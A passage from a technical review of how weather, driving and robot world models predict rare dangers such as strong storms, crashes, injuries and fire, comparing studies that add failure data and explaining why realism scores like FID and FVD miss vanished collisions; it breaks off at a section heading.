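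These papers also don't repeat the experiment of removing strong storms from the training data. The point about averages doesn't invalidate that experiment, because all the FourCastNet models had the same training objective and only those trained without strong storms failed so badly. We don't know whether a newer probabilistic model would fail in the same way.

The latest tests on cyclones suggest that severity is still harder to predict than location. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, it tended to underestimate peak winds, while the ensemble stayed closer to the reference. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*,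 describe a similar pattern across 73 peer-reviewed studies. For instance, when a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, learned models predicted its timing and position better than physics-based models, but not how abruptly the temperature would fall.

One recent model, StormGen, produced storms more extreme than those it had trained on. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld from training the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall over southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak.

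StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm. This makes it useful for testing flood defences, but it doesn't show that the model would have predicted an extreme storm unprompted. It also overestimated Hurricane Harvey's rainfall over two watersheds near Houston, with a median 24-hour forecast of 268 millimetres against a reference figure of 168.

### What carries over to video models

The finding about average scores should also apply to driving and robot models, because they too train on an average error. The success with other basins is encouraging for transfer between countries. A car hitting a cyclist involves much the same process in Lagos as in Lyon, so crash footage from one country may well help in another. What a model learns about the moments before a crash would be harder to transfer, because people drive differently in different places.

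The consequences of the failure on severity are less clear for a planner. If a model trained on minor collisions predicts a minor collision where a fatal one would occur, the planner still has a reason to brake. The error matters more when every option ends in contact and the planner has to choose between, say, scraping a barrier and hitting a lorry head-on. It also matters if the model was trained only on near misses, since it may then predict no contact at all.

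In some respects, video models have a harder task than FourCastNet. They have to infer speed and distance from images, while FourCastNet receives wind and pressure directly. Weather records also have no survivorship bias, because people can't prevent a hurricane the way a driver can prevent a crash by braking. Strong storms were also far from rare in FourCastNet's full training set, where about one snapshot in 20 had a tropical pressure below 970 hPa. The model's good forecasts after training on that set don't show that a model can learn from events as rare as crashes.

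Broad pretraining gives video models one major advantage. FourCastNet learned only from ERA5, so removing strong storms from that dataset left the model with no examples of them. To run the equivalent experiment on a video model, researchers would have to remove high-speed crashes from both its pretraining video and its driving data.

### Ordinary tasks with the wrong tools

Weather tests don't measure how models handle new kinds of harm. The closest evidence from video models concerns unusual uses of everyday objects. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong et al., 2026) introduced Tailor-Bench, a benchmark of 80 tasks such as driving in a nail. Each task comes with one regular tool (for the nail, a hammer), two unconventional tools that would work (such as a heavy book) and two impossible tools that would not (such as a sponge). Some prompts require the model to show what will happen, while others describe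 the outcome for it to depict.

Human judges answered a list of questions about each result, such as whether the object ended in the right state and whether the force came from a suitable part of the tool. The table shows the share of these items that four video models got right when the prompt did not reveal the outcome.

| Video model | Regular tool | Unconventional tool | Impossible tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
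| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 47% | 34% | 20% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| Sora 2 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 80% | 47% | 42% |

Image generators showed the same decline. The best, Nano-Banana-2, fell from 78% to 55% and then to 51%. With impossible tools, describing the correct outcome in the prompt hardly helped the two best video models. Sora 2 rose from 45% to 47% and Veo from 42% to 44%.

The scores for impossible tools are the most relevant to safety because these tasks require the model to predict a failure. In one kind of error, the model predicts that a sponge will cut a carrot as a knife would. The robot world models that predicted success after a failed grasp made a similar error.

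Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a grasp of physical principles and rely on common patterns. The scores support this only in part, because the models often failed to set up the scene correctly. For Sora 2, the human score for including the right objects with the right properties fell from 83% with regular tools to 48% with impossible ones, a larger drop than the one in the table. If the model draws a rigid sponge that cuts a carrot, the error may lie in the sponge's properties rather than in the model's physics. The video models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark tests whether tools work and does not cover injuries to people.

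### Why injury is harder to predict than collision

Video usually shows a collision, but it may not show an injury inside a person's body. A concussion, a cracked rib or internal bleeding may leave no visible sign for hours, so two videos can look identical even if somebody is seriously hurt in only one of them.

Injury also depends on the victim. If a household robot knocks over a healthy 25-year-old, they may get up with a bruise, while an 80-year-old with brittle bones may break a hip. A model could predict both falls perfectly and still fail to distinguish the serious one. To do so, its latent would need information about age and health, some of which no camera records. A thermal camera can measure the missing temperature of the overheating wax, but no comparable sensor measures the strength of a stranger's bones.

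Training data that link accidents to injuries are also scarce. Hospitals record injuries but rarely have video of how they happened, and internet videos of falls rarely come with a diagnosis. Training a model to predict the next frames or latents does little to make it represent a fracture that never affects them.

Some harm also comes much later than its cause. A robot may leave a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, and a child may pull the pan down ten minutes later. At a tenth of a second per step, the model would need 6,000 steps to reach the injury, whereas most of the rollouts described so far last a few dozen. A person avoids this mistake without simulating the next ten minutes, because they know that protruding handles are dangerous.

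Developers can avoid part of the problem by treating any forceful contact with a person as harmful. This rule covers many injuries from moving machines and requires the model to predict only the contact and its speed. But the predicted speed has to be accurate, and Chen and colleagues found that generated crashes often break basic laws of motion. The rule also doesn't cover burns, poisoning or smoke inhalation.

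### Tests of robot safety in a video simulator

The most direct evidence on human injury comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which uses a version of the video generator Veo to predict what a robot's cameras would see as the robot carries out a policy's actions. The researchers added hazards to images of ordinary scenes, then ran the policy in the simulator and looked for unsafe behavior.

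The team left out cases that anyone could recognize as unsafe from the instruction alone, such as an order to pour bleach over an electronic device. In one of the scenes they kept, a person's hand is near a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" In the simulated video, the robot reaches for the block and its gripper touches the hand. The team recreated the scenarios with real props and observed the unsafe behaviors that the simulator had predicted.

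This is a good sign that a general video model can extend to a setting that would be risky to record. However, the test covers only visible contact, not whether the hand would be hurt. Recreating predicted failures also checks only for false alarms, whereas survivorship bias and optimism would cause the simulator to miss dangers. To find those misses, researchers would have to recreate scenes in which it predicted that nothing would go wrong.

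### Recognizing danger in words

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks cover a much wider range of injuries but test a different ability. The original, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether AI models can judge which situations and actions are safe. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the benchmark's data as questions about images and text, some based on real injury reports, and scores models by how often they agree with people about what is safe.

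*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces an expanded version, ASIMOV-2.0, built from hospital injury reports and a list of safety constraints for robots. Its scenarios come as text, images and videos, and Veo 3 generated the videos. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) quotes one of its questions, about how severe the most likely injury would be after an action. Injury severity is much closer to what a safe household robot needs to know than whether two objects will touch.

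However, the benchmarks test models that answer questions in words, many of them vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Such a model's training data may include thousands of statements that hot oil burns skin. The model can identify that a toddler reaching for a frying pan is in danger without predicting any frame of what happens next. A high score on ASIMOV-2.0 is therefore no evidence that a world model's latent differs between a hot pan and a cold one. The generated videos aren't strong evidence that Veo can predict accidents either, because the scenarios came from injury reports and Veo did not have to infer that an accident was coming.

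A developer could combine the two kinds of model by using a vision-language model to flag dangerous-looking rollouts from the world model. This would add knowledge about injuries that video alone lacks. But the vision-language model can assess only the rollouts the world model generates. If a rollout shows the toddler stopping short of the pan, the vision-language model may well not flag it.

### Fire, smoke and burns

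No published test seems to measure how reliably a video or robot world model predicts whether something will catch fire, whether smoke will fill a room, whether a person will be burned or how severe a fall will be. Waymo's simulated drive out of a fire is only a demonstration, and the fire in it is already burning. The wax experiment is probably the closest controlled test, but it involved one substance, one hotplate and a model trained on recordings of the same task.

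Models may represent some stages of a fire better than others. Flames and smoke are easy to see and common in internet video, so a broadly pretrained model may represent them fairly well once they appear. The useful time to act is earlier, when a cloth is lying against a heater or a battery is overheating inside its case. An ordinary camera may show almost nothing at that point, and in most household recordings of a cloth near a heater, the cloth doesn't catch fire.

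## Which added data help, and at what cost

To get examples of dangers that ordinary recordings leave out, developers have caused crashes in simulators, searched archives of real driving for accidents, let an agent seek out situations that its model predicts badly, and altered recorded scenes to make them more dangerous. In robotics, where a failure may be as minor as a dropped cup, they have also made machines fail on purpose.

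Some of these projects retrain a world model so that it predicts accidents better. Others train a driving policy and use a world model only as a simulator for training. Safer driving isn't evidence of a better world model, because a policy can learn to brake earlier without any world model becoming more accurate.

### Unsafe driving in a simulator

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a driving world model on real recordings together with unsafe driving from CARLA, an open-source simulator. They started from CogVideoX, a general video generator, and used 4.9-second clips from three sources.

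| Source | Clips | What the clips show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenDV | 4 million | Ordinary driving from online video, without measured paths |
| NAVSIM | 85,000 | Ordinary driving with measured paths |
| CARLA, safe half | about 44,000 | A competent driving program |
| CARLA, unsafe half | about 44,000 | The same program, then a reckless one |

The unsafe clips make up about 1% of the total. In each, the competent program drives for one second, then another program takes over for four seconds. It may turn the wheel, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead.

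During training, the model always receives the car's path for the CARLA clips but receives it for only half of the NAVSIM clips. The car's swerves in the CARLA clips can't be predicted from the first second, and Yang and colleagues feared that unexplained swerves would interfere with what the model learns about normal driving. Supplying the path also links the danger to the car's action, a link that logs of careful drivers rarely show.

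The ReSim paper measures the effect of the simulated clips by comparing the model with a version trained without them. One test used the Waymo Open Dataset, which was excluded from training. Each model received a path that a human driver had taken, and software then estimated the path shown in the generated video. In a second test, the models helped choose between two driving policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. A separate network trained on CARLA scored the videos from both versions of ReSim, while Vista used its own uncertainty-based score.

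| Model | Average gap between given and generated path | NAVSIM score of the chosen paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Best achievable | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The gap for real video is the lowest achievable, and it isn't zero because the path-estimating software makes errors. The simulated clips roughly halved the excess over that minimum, from 0.60 to 0.28. The gain was more modest in the second test, where averaging the two policies' paths without a world model scored 66.8.

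The first test used paths that human drivers had taken safely, so it doesn't show that ReSim predicts accidents. The evidence on unsafe paths in real scenes comes mainly from 15 people who each answered 40 questions comparing videos from the three models. They preferred ReSim's videos both for realism and for how well they followed the path. Viewers can see whether a car leaves the road as instructed, but they can't easily tell whether a real crash would have unfolded that way. Measuring collision recall on recorded crashes, where the neutral world model scored 86%, would be much more informative.

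All of the unsafe strategies are also mistakes by the camera car. A model trained on them may learn what happens when its own car swerves, but the added data don't deliberately include events such as a child running out or another driver ignoring a red light. Yang and colleagues also illustrate a failure in which a car drives through a parapet, the kind of error the added data should prevent.

### Robots that fail on purpose

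A robot arm can repeat the same situation with a different action, which is impossible on a public road. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this to study which failures are most useful for training a world model. Their method, CureWM, keeps a successful demonstration unchanged up to a chosen moment, then alters the rest at several levels of severity. The alterations, such as weakening the grip, are made as in MiraBench. The robot carries out each altered version, in simulation or in reality, to check whether it fails.

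The resulting recordings begin alike and end differently because of the action. In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrians, this would be like repeating the moments when drivers braked, but having them keep driving instead.

Xu and colleagues compared these failures with ones that the robot's own policy happened to produce, using the same number of failures per task and the same amount of training. The world model rates each action's chance of success from 0 to 1, although the ratings aren't calibrated probabilities. After training on altered demonstrations, it rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones on average, compared with 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. The model therefore seems to learn much more from a failure when it can compare it with a success from the same starting point.

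On one set of simulated tasks, a model retrained without failures gave optimistic ratings to 80% of failing actions, while four models retrained with CureWM did so for 30–43%. In two evaluations with a real robot arm moving a cup, the predicted video resembled success in 27 of 30 failing cases without the added failures. Adding them reduced the count to 10 for one model and 12 for another.

But some of the drop in optimistic ratings came from a general shift towards predicting failure. In the model with the fewest optimistic ratings, the share of successful actions rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, CureWM's model rated only 2.5% of failing actions optimistically, but it also rated 99% of successful actions as failures. This bias was just as strong before the extra training.

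The same network also controlled the robot, and training on failures made that control worse at first. After 5,000 steps of training on failed grasps in a simulated kitchen, the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training brought this back up to 26.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, simulating about 62,000 runs by shifting the position, angle or timing of successful grasps. Of these runs, 13,577 involved a failure. Before any retraining, they compared five robot world models with a baseline that repeats the first frame. The best model's error in predicting how objects moved was only about 10% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

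They then retrained three models on a mix in which nearly half of the segments came from failed runs. They did this once with the usual training objective, and once with an objective that put extra weight on the object and the point of contact and added the task of tracking points on the object's surface.

| Model | Object error before | After adding data | After adding data and changing the objective |
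| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |

Nearly all of the gain in the two models that improved came from the data, which suggests that the main problem is missing outcomes rather than the training objective. But the same data made DreamDojo's predictions of objects worse, even as its predictions of the gripper improved.

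Much of the gain may also be unrelated to failure. Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 21% on clips related to failure but by 37% on the others, so the model may mostly have adapted to the simulator. In a more direct comparison, Zhao and colleagues added failures in which the gripper closes without securing the object, and the error on such contacts fell by 18%. Successful grasps were still better for teaching the model that a held object stays in the gripper.

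Transfer to real recordings was small but positive. On 300 recordings of real failures, which the team used only for testing, image accuracy rose by 0.68 decibels, which is about 14% less squared error per pixel.

### Searching millions of drives

Footage of real accidents has no simulator artefacts, but someone has to find it. Nexar has millions of drives recorded by its dashcams, and it used its first collision detector, BADAS-1.0, to find training data for its second (Goldshmidt et al., 2026). BADAS-1.0 scored unlabelled drives, and professional annotators confirmed or rejected each clip above a risk threshold. When annotators rejected a clip that BADAS-1.0 had confidently flagged, the team kept it as a difficult example of safe driving.

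A second search used Atlas, Nexar's index of recordings by place, weather, road type, time of day, and visible objects. The team searched it for situations that BADAS-1.0 handled badly, such as animals crossing the road, intersections at night, and snow.

| Labelled videos | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Hard braking | none listed | 34,900 |
| Safe | 20,000 | 119,500 |
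| Total | 40,000 | 178,500 |

The dataset more than quadrupled, but only about 4,100 of the 138,500 added videos are in the dangerous category. The search mostly found non-dangerous examples, which is consistent with one of the clearest gains, a drop in the false positive rate on Nexar's main test from 10.9% to 4.6%.

On a separate set of 888 clips of rarer situations, the F1 score rose in nine of ten groups and was already perfect in the tenth.

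| Group | F1, BADAS-1.0 | F1, BADAS-2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 0.803 | 0.973 |
| Infrastructure | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Animal | 0.842 | 0.938 |
| Overtaking | 0.853 | 0.938 |
| Rain | 0.868 | 0.961 |
| Cyclist | 0.896 | 0.923 |
| Pedestrian | 0.929 | 0.981 |
| Snow | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Fog | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The groups of events are small. The figures given earlier for warnings before the event are consistent with the number flagged in time rising from 72 to 86 out of 109 animal events. The slight drop for pedestrians would be one event out of 79. The team also changed the training procedure between versions and reports no version trained on an equally large random sample, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the search.

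A model used to search an archive for dangerous events also tends to find the kinds it already detects well. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 collisions with cars and 1,000 with animals, and the old model gives a high score to 900 of the car collisions and 500 of the animal collisions. The new training set will then contain fewer animal collisions than car collisions, and the 500 missing animal collisions will be those least like the old model's training data. Searching again with the new model may recover some of them, but annotators will never see a kind of accident that always scores low.

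Atlas reduces this problem because a query for deer on a road at night doesn't depend on the detector flagging the deer as dangerous, but someone has to think of querying for deer. A jolt recorded by the dashcam's motion sensor would be another independent trigger, though it wouldn't catch near misses without hard braking.

Goldshmidt and colleagues also used the search by BADAS-1.0 to help fill the 888-clip test set. If both versions miss some kind of accident, the test may have no clips of it and so may not reveal the failure.

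BADAS-2.0 isn't a full world model either. It uses V-JEPA 2's prediction of the scene one second ahead, but it outputs a single probability of collision and can't compare braking with swerving, which a planner needs to do. The mined clips could also help train a dynamics model if someone estimates the car's path in each one, as the Wisconsin team did for its accident videos.

### Letting the model choose what to record

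Hansen and Wang used the world model's uncertainty to choose what to record next. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including video games, walking robots and robot arms, and sorted its hallucinations into three kinds.

- **Perceptual.** The encoder and decoder fail to reproduce what is in front of them. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model put the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data.
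- **Action-marginalized.** The predicted future hardly changes when the action does, as in the worked example in which braking and continuing got the same risk.
- **Scene-diverging.** A long rollout arrives at something impossible, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

They also proposed three warning signals, none of which needs labels. The simplest turns the predicted latent ẑ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

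u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A latent for a scene that the model has learned well should change little in the round trip. The model makes a prediction by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps, and the other two signals use this process. One measures how much the estimate of the final latent shifts between the later steps. The other measures how much the predictions vary when the process is repeated from different noise. All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion. After this adjustment, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout across 9,000 held-out sequences.

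The first remedy, coverage-aware sampling, requires no new data. The 20 tasks with the fewest frames supplied only 0.7% of all frames, so ordinary training rarely used them. Sampling every task equally raised their share to about 10%. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on average, and predictions became more sensitive to the action. But rollouts did not improve on ten tasks that were missing from the training data.

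The method needs labels that divide the data into groups, and it treats all frames within a group alike. This seriously limits its use for rare dangers, because it would treat an hour of city driving with one near miss the same as any other hour of city driving.

The second remedy is to collect new data. In one method, called curiosity, the model simulates several action sequences, scores each by the round-trip signal, and carries out the one it is likely to predict worst. Hansen and Wang gathered 50 trajectories this way for each of the ten new tasks, and 50 from each of several other sources. They updated the whole model on each set and measured how well a planner using it performed.

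| Added data | Rollout quality relative to a frozen picture, in decibels | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| No movement | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Data collected through curiosity did nearly as well as expert data, without needing an expert. Adding data from random actions greatly improved the rollouts but lowered the task score, so a model can predict better on average while becoming worse for planning. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so the small differences may be noise.

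Most of the improvement in rollouts depended on updating the encoder. When Hansen and Wang froze it and updated only the dynamics model with the random-action data, rollout quality stayed at −11.3. In the neutral world model, however, frozen encoders were good enough. The difference may lie in pretraining, because a general-purpose video encoder reproduced the ten unfamiliar tasks far better than Hansen and Wang's encoder did before updating. If a danger looks unlike anything in the training data, training only the dynamics model on new recordings may therefore help little.

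All 50 of those "real" trajectories came from simulators, where crashes do no harm. Exploring by curiosity would be dangerous on a public road, because the situations that a car's model predicts worst are likely to include ones in which people get hurt. Adding a safety filter doesn't solve this. UNISafe, the filter that measures disagreement among small networks, steers a robot away from the same unfamiliar transitions that curiosity steers it towards, so it would block many of the experiments that curiosity led a car to propose.

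Curiosity can still be useful where developers have limited the harm from failure. A robot can explore with soft objects and limited force, and a car can explore on a closed track with dummies. Developers can also apply the signals to existing recordings and send the worst-predicted clips to annotators, which is another form of mining. But the signals won't find errors in confident predictions. The car on the slippery zone crashed while the predictions of UNISafe's networks all agreed, and a model trained only on pedestrians who stop at the kerb may predict with the same confidence that the next one will stop.

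### Training the driver instead of the model

*World Engine* (2026) reports the largest of these driving experiments, but its purpose is to improve a policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a driving policy on ordinary recordings, then replay those recordings to find scenes in which the policy would crash or leave the road.
2. Rebuild each scene in three dimensions, so that software can render it from positions the original car never occupied.
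3. Use a behaviour model to generate new movements for the surrounding traffic, such as a sudden cut-in.
4. Let the policy practise in these scenes, rewarding safety, comfort and progress, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

Step 1 found 5,340 difficult scenes in nuPlan, a public dataset, and the system produced about 31,500 training frames from them. The test used 288 rare scenes from separate recordings, each simulated for four seconds. An attempt succeeded if the car neither collided nor left the road.

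| Further training on | Success | Progress score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive practice, no behaviour model | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive practice with behaviour model | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full method in *World Engine* cut failures by more than half. More practice on the original rare recordings did not help, so the benefit came from the variations. With synthetic replays, the success rate was nearly the same, but the car made much less progress. The paper estimates by extrapolation that matching the gain with ordinary recordings alone would take at least ten times as much data.

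A second trial used a production system from Huawei, with a policy trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% in rare cut-in scenes, but collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes fell by only 15.8%. Part of this difference may come from the behaviour model, which *World Engine* says is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists. On the road, the improved policy drove 200 kilometres without an intervention, compared with one intervention for the original. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a policy that needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without any.

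None of this fixes the behaviour model, which is the system's world model. While generating traffic, the software pushes overlapping road users apart and pulls them back towards their lanes. This makes the scenes more plausible, but it also makes them less likely to include crashes between other vehicles, which the car might also have to avoid.

Adding failed attempts to the training data can improve a world model but worsen a policy that imitates the data. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) describes adding 8,000 failed attempts at pushing a block. The imitating policy's success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6% because it copied the failures. The average success rate of a policy trained inside a world model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, since a failed push still shows how blocks move. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but the added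 data also made the world model less likely to predict success after noisy actions.

### Borrowing from real crashes

One objection to synthetic traffic is that the software often makes other drivers unrealistically aggressive. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real crashes to correct this in *Real-world Crash Grounding* (RCG). They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and discarded those with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash. This left 144 crashes involving 385 road users, whose paths they estimated with existing vision software.

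A network first learned to group safe and unsafe behavior in ordinary driving, then adjusted the grouping using the crashes. To create a dangerous scene, the system generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle, keeps the six that come closest to the car being trained, and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behavior. Stoler and colleagues added this step to two existing scene generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained a driving policy with each.

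| Training scenes | Success | Crashes | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous scenes | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with real crashes | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with real crashes | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 9.2% in success, which is between three and four percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from the policies leaving the road less often. Training on dangerous scenes made the policies crash less, but basing those scenes on real crashes hardly changed the crash rate. With SEAL, the rate was 30.7% whether or not the network had trained on the 144 crashes. More realistic opponents may have taught the policies to swerve less wildly, which is useful, but one would hope that accident footage taught them to avoid crashes.

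*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) transfers patterns from a small library of real crashes to many ordinary driving scenes. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) inserts new road users into recorded scenes to create situations that the original logs do not contain.

Crash-video generators could supply images as well as paths. *Ctrl-Crash* can generate several outcomes from the same first frame and initial positions, which is the kind of contrast that helped the robots. Its evaluation used a standard video-quality score and people's ratings of realism and quality, so it doesn't show that the right action leads to the right outcome. Chen and colleagues found that further training on their crash collection made at least some collisions more physically plausible. In one example, a van passed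 through another vehicle before the training and pushed it sideways afterwards.

Generated crashes are risky training data for a world model because the generator, itself a kind of world model, can't add facts about crashes that neither its training data nor its designers supplied. If its videos show struck cyclists landing too close to the point of impact, a model trained on them will learn the same error. Generated crashes are safer for training a classifier, which only needs to recognize the event. *FailureGen* (2026) reports that failures generated by a world model improved the recognition of robot failures in real recordings.

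### What each approach gains and costs

The gains in this table use different measures, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Source of danger | Work | What improved | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless driving in a simulator | Yang and colleagues | World model: path error from 1.18 to 0.86 | Only the camera car misbehaves |
| Altered robot demonstrations | Xu and colleagues | World model: optimistic ratings of failures from 80% to 30–43% | More successes rated as failures |
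| Shifted grasps in a simulator | Zhao and colleagues | World model: object error down 28% in one model | Object error up in another |
| Mined dashcam video | Goldshmidt and colleagues | Detector: false positives from 10.9% to 4.6% | The searcher's blind spots |
| Curiosity | Hansen and Wang | World model: task score from 0.28 to 0.33 | Too dangerous outside simulators and controlled settings |
| Rebuilt and altered scenes | *World Engine* | Policy: success from 73.7% to 88.9% | Starts only from failures found in logs |
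| Surveillance video of crashes | Stoler and colleagues | Policy: success up 3–4 points | Crash rate unchanged |

The altered robot demonstrations are the best evidence that added data can repair a world model, because the comparison kept the number of failures the same and changed only their type. For driving, the evidence that added data help is stronger for detectors and policies than for world models.

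False alarms are a cost of almost any dataset that contains far more accidents than life does. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of crashes and safe moments and gives a new moment a 90% chance of a crash. If only one moment in 100,000 on the road leads to a crash, the estimate needs correcting:

real odds = predicted odds × (real ratio of crashes to safe moments) / (training ratio)

The predicted odds are 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are about 9 in 100,000, or a chance of one in 11,000. The correction assumes that both the crashes and the safe moments in training resemble real ones. It also needs a starting probability, which a model that generates a single video doesn't provide.

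Added data can also teach a model what accident footage looks like instead of teaching it about the accident itself. This is the main doubt about training the neutral world model on dashcam crashes. Half of Yang and colleagues' CARLA clips are safe, which partly guards against the problem, but a clip that looks like CARLA is still far more likely to be dangerous than one that looks real. Altered demonstrations avoid the problem almost entirely because the successful and failed versions start from the same image.

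Simulator artefacts do the most harm when they appear in dangerous situations. The rebuilt scenes in *World Engine* look good near the original car's path but deteriorate further away. A car that swerves to avoid a crash leaves that path, so the policy may learn to react to smeared images that a real camera would not produce.

Most of these datasets are also narrow. *M4World* (2026) describes adapting a simulator with a few clips of a truck hauling a tree, after which a detector trained on the simulated clips found such trucks more often. That fixes one gap, which someone had to notice first. None of the collections in the table covers fires or burns, and more video can't provide temperatures that only a thermal camera would record.

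The ethical limits on causing harm differ from those on recording it. *World Engine* says that "society cannot afford to collect safety-critical data at scale", and nobody could justify asking a safety driver to brake late to produce training data. Using dummies and closed tracks removes most of the risk, but a dummy on a cart doesn't reproduce pedestrian behavior such as hesitating or looking up from a phone.

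Mining footage of past accidents is the easiest way of adding data to defend, because it requires no new harm. But a pedestrian struck in front of a stranger's dashcam has not agreed to become training data, and annotators have to watch the collision to label it. Blurring faces protects the victims' privacy but also hides where they were looking, which may be the best clue to whether they had seen the car.

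## How reliability on rare events can be measured

Developers who add accidents to a model's training data need to know whether its predictions of accidents have improved. The scores they report most often are a poor guide, because they measure how realistic the generated video looks or how accurate a system is on average.

### Why realism scores miss vanished collisions

Two standard realism scores are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for single images, and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), for clips. For either one, researchers run real and generated material through an existing recognition network, which turns each image or clip into a list of features. They then compare the two sets of features:

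D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices describing how the features vary together, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With a single feature, whose standard deviations in the two sets are σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Suppose that feature is 1 for a clip with a collision and 0 for any other clip, and that one real clip in 1,000 contains a collision. A model that never generates a collision has a distance of 0.001. If the model also makes every clip too bright by a tenth of the normal variation in brightness, the distance rises by 0.01. An engineer trying to lower the distance would gain ten times as much from fixing the brightness as from adding the missing collisions.

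The formula also ignores which generated clip belongs to which real one. If 50 of 100 similar-looking scenes lead to a collision, a model could predict a safe ending for those 50 and a collision for the other 50. It would produce the right mix of outcomes, so its distance could be close to zero, even though its collision recall would be 0% and its false collision rate 100%.

In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the neutral world model's realism scores were comparable to or better than those of Vista and GEM, which missed about nine in ten collisions. The team computed these scores on collision-free clips, so they could not measure how the models handle crashes. Scoring accident clips would help, but distance scores such as FVD (Fréchet video distance) are unreliable on small sets. The team computed FVD with 400 features per clip on only 50 clips from MM-AU, far too few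 to estimate how the features vary together. *SafeMVDrive* (2025) notes that FID, a similar score for images, generally falls as the number of images rises, and it cut one set to 41 videos to make a comparison fair.

Realistic appearance is also a weak indicator of correct physics. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated vehicles braking and changing lanes, recorded their exact motion, and had 12 video world models generate the same manoeuvres. Ten models came within 20% of the original video's score for the vehicle's path. None reached 92% of its score for dynamics, which measures whether the motion is physically possible and changes correctly with conditions such as road friction. Visual quality correlated only weakly with these physical measures. A generated emergency stop can look smooth but show the wrong stopping distance, and a planner needs that distance to be accurate.

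In robotics, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares models that predict what a robot's touch sensor will record. Genie Envisioner's predictions were closer to the true readings than Vidar's (similarity scores of 0.456 and 0.278), but it completed 0% of the tasks, while Vidar completed 70%. *World-in-World* (2025) similarly found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and that how well a model could be controlled mattered more.

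Some developers now report collisions as well. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports a collision rate alongside FID and FVD, and tests paths that the car did not take. However, a collision rate is informative only when compared with the rate that should have occurred. If some of the scenes should have ended in a collision, a model that never generates one is wrong, even though its collision rate of zero looks ideal.

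### Why most alarms can be false

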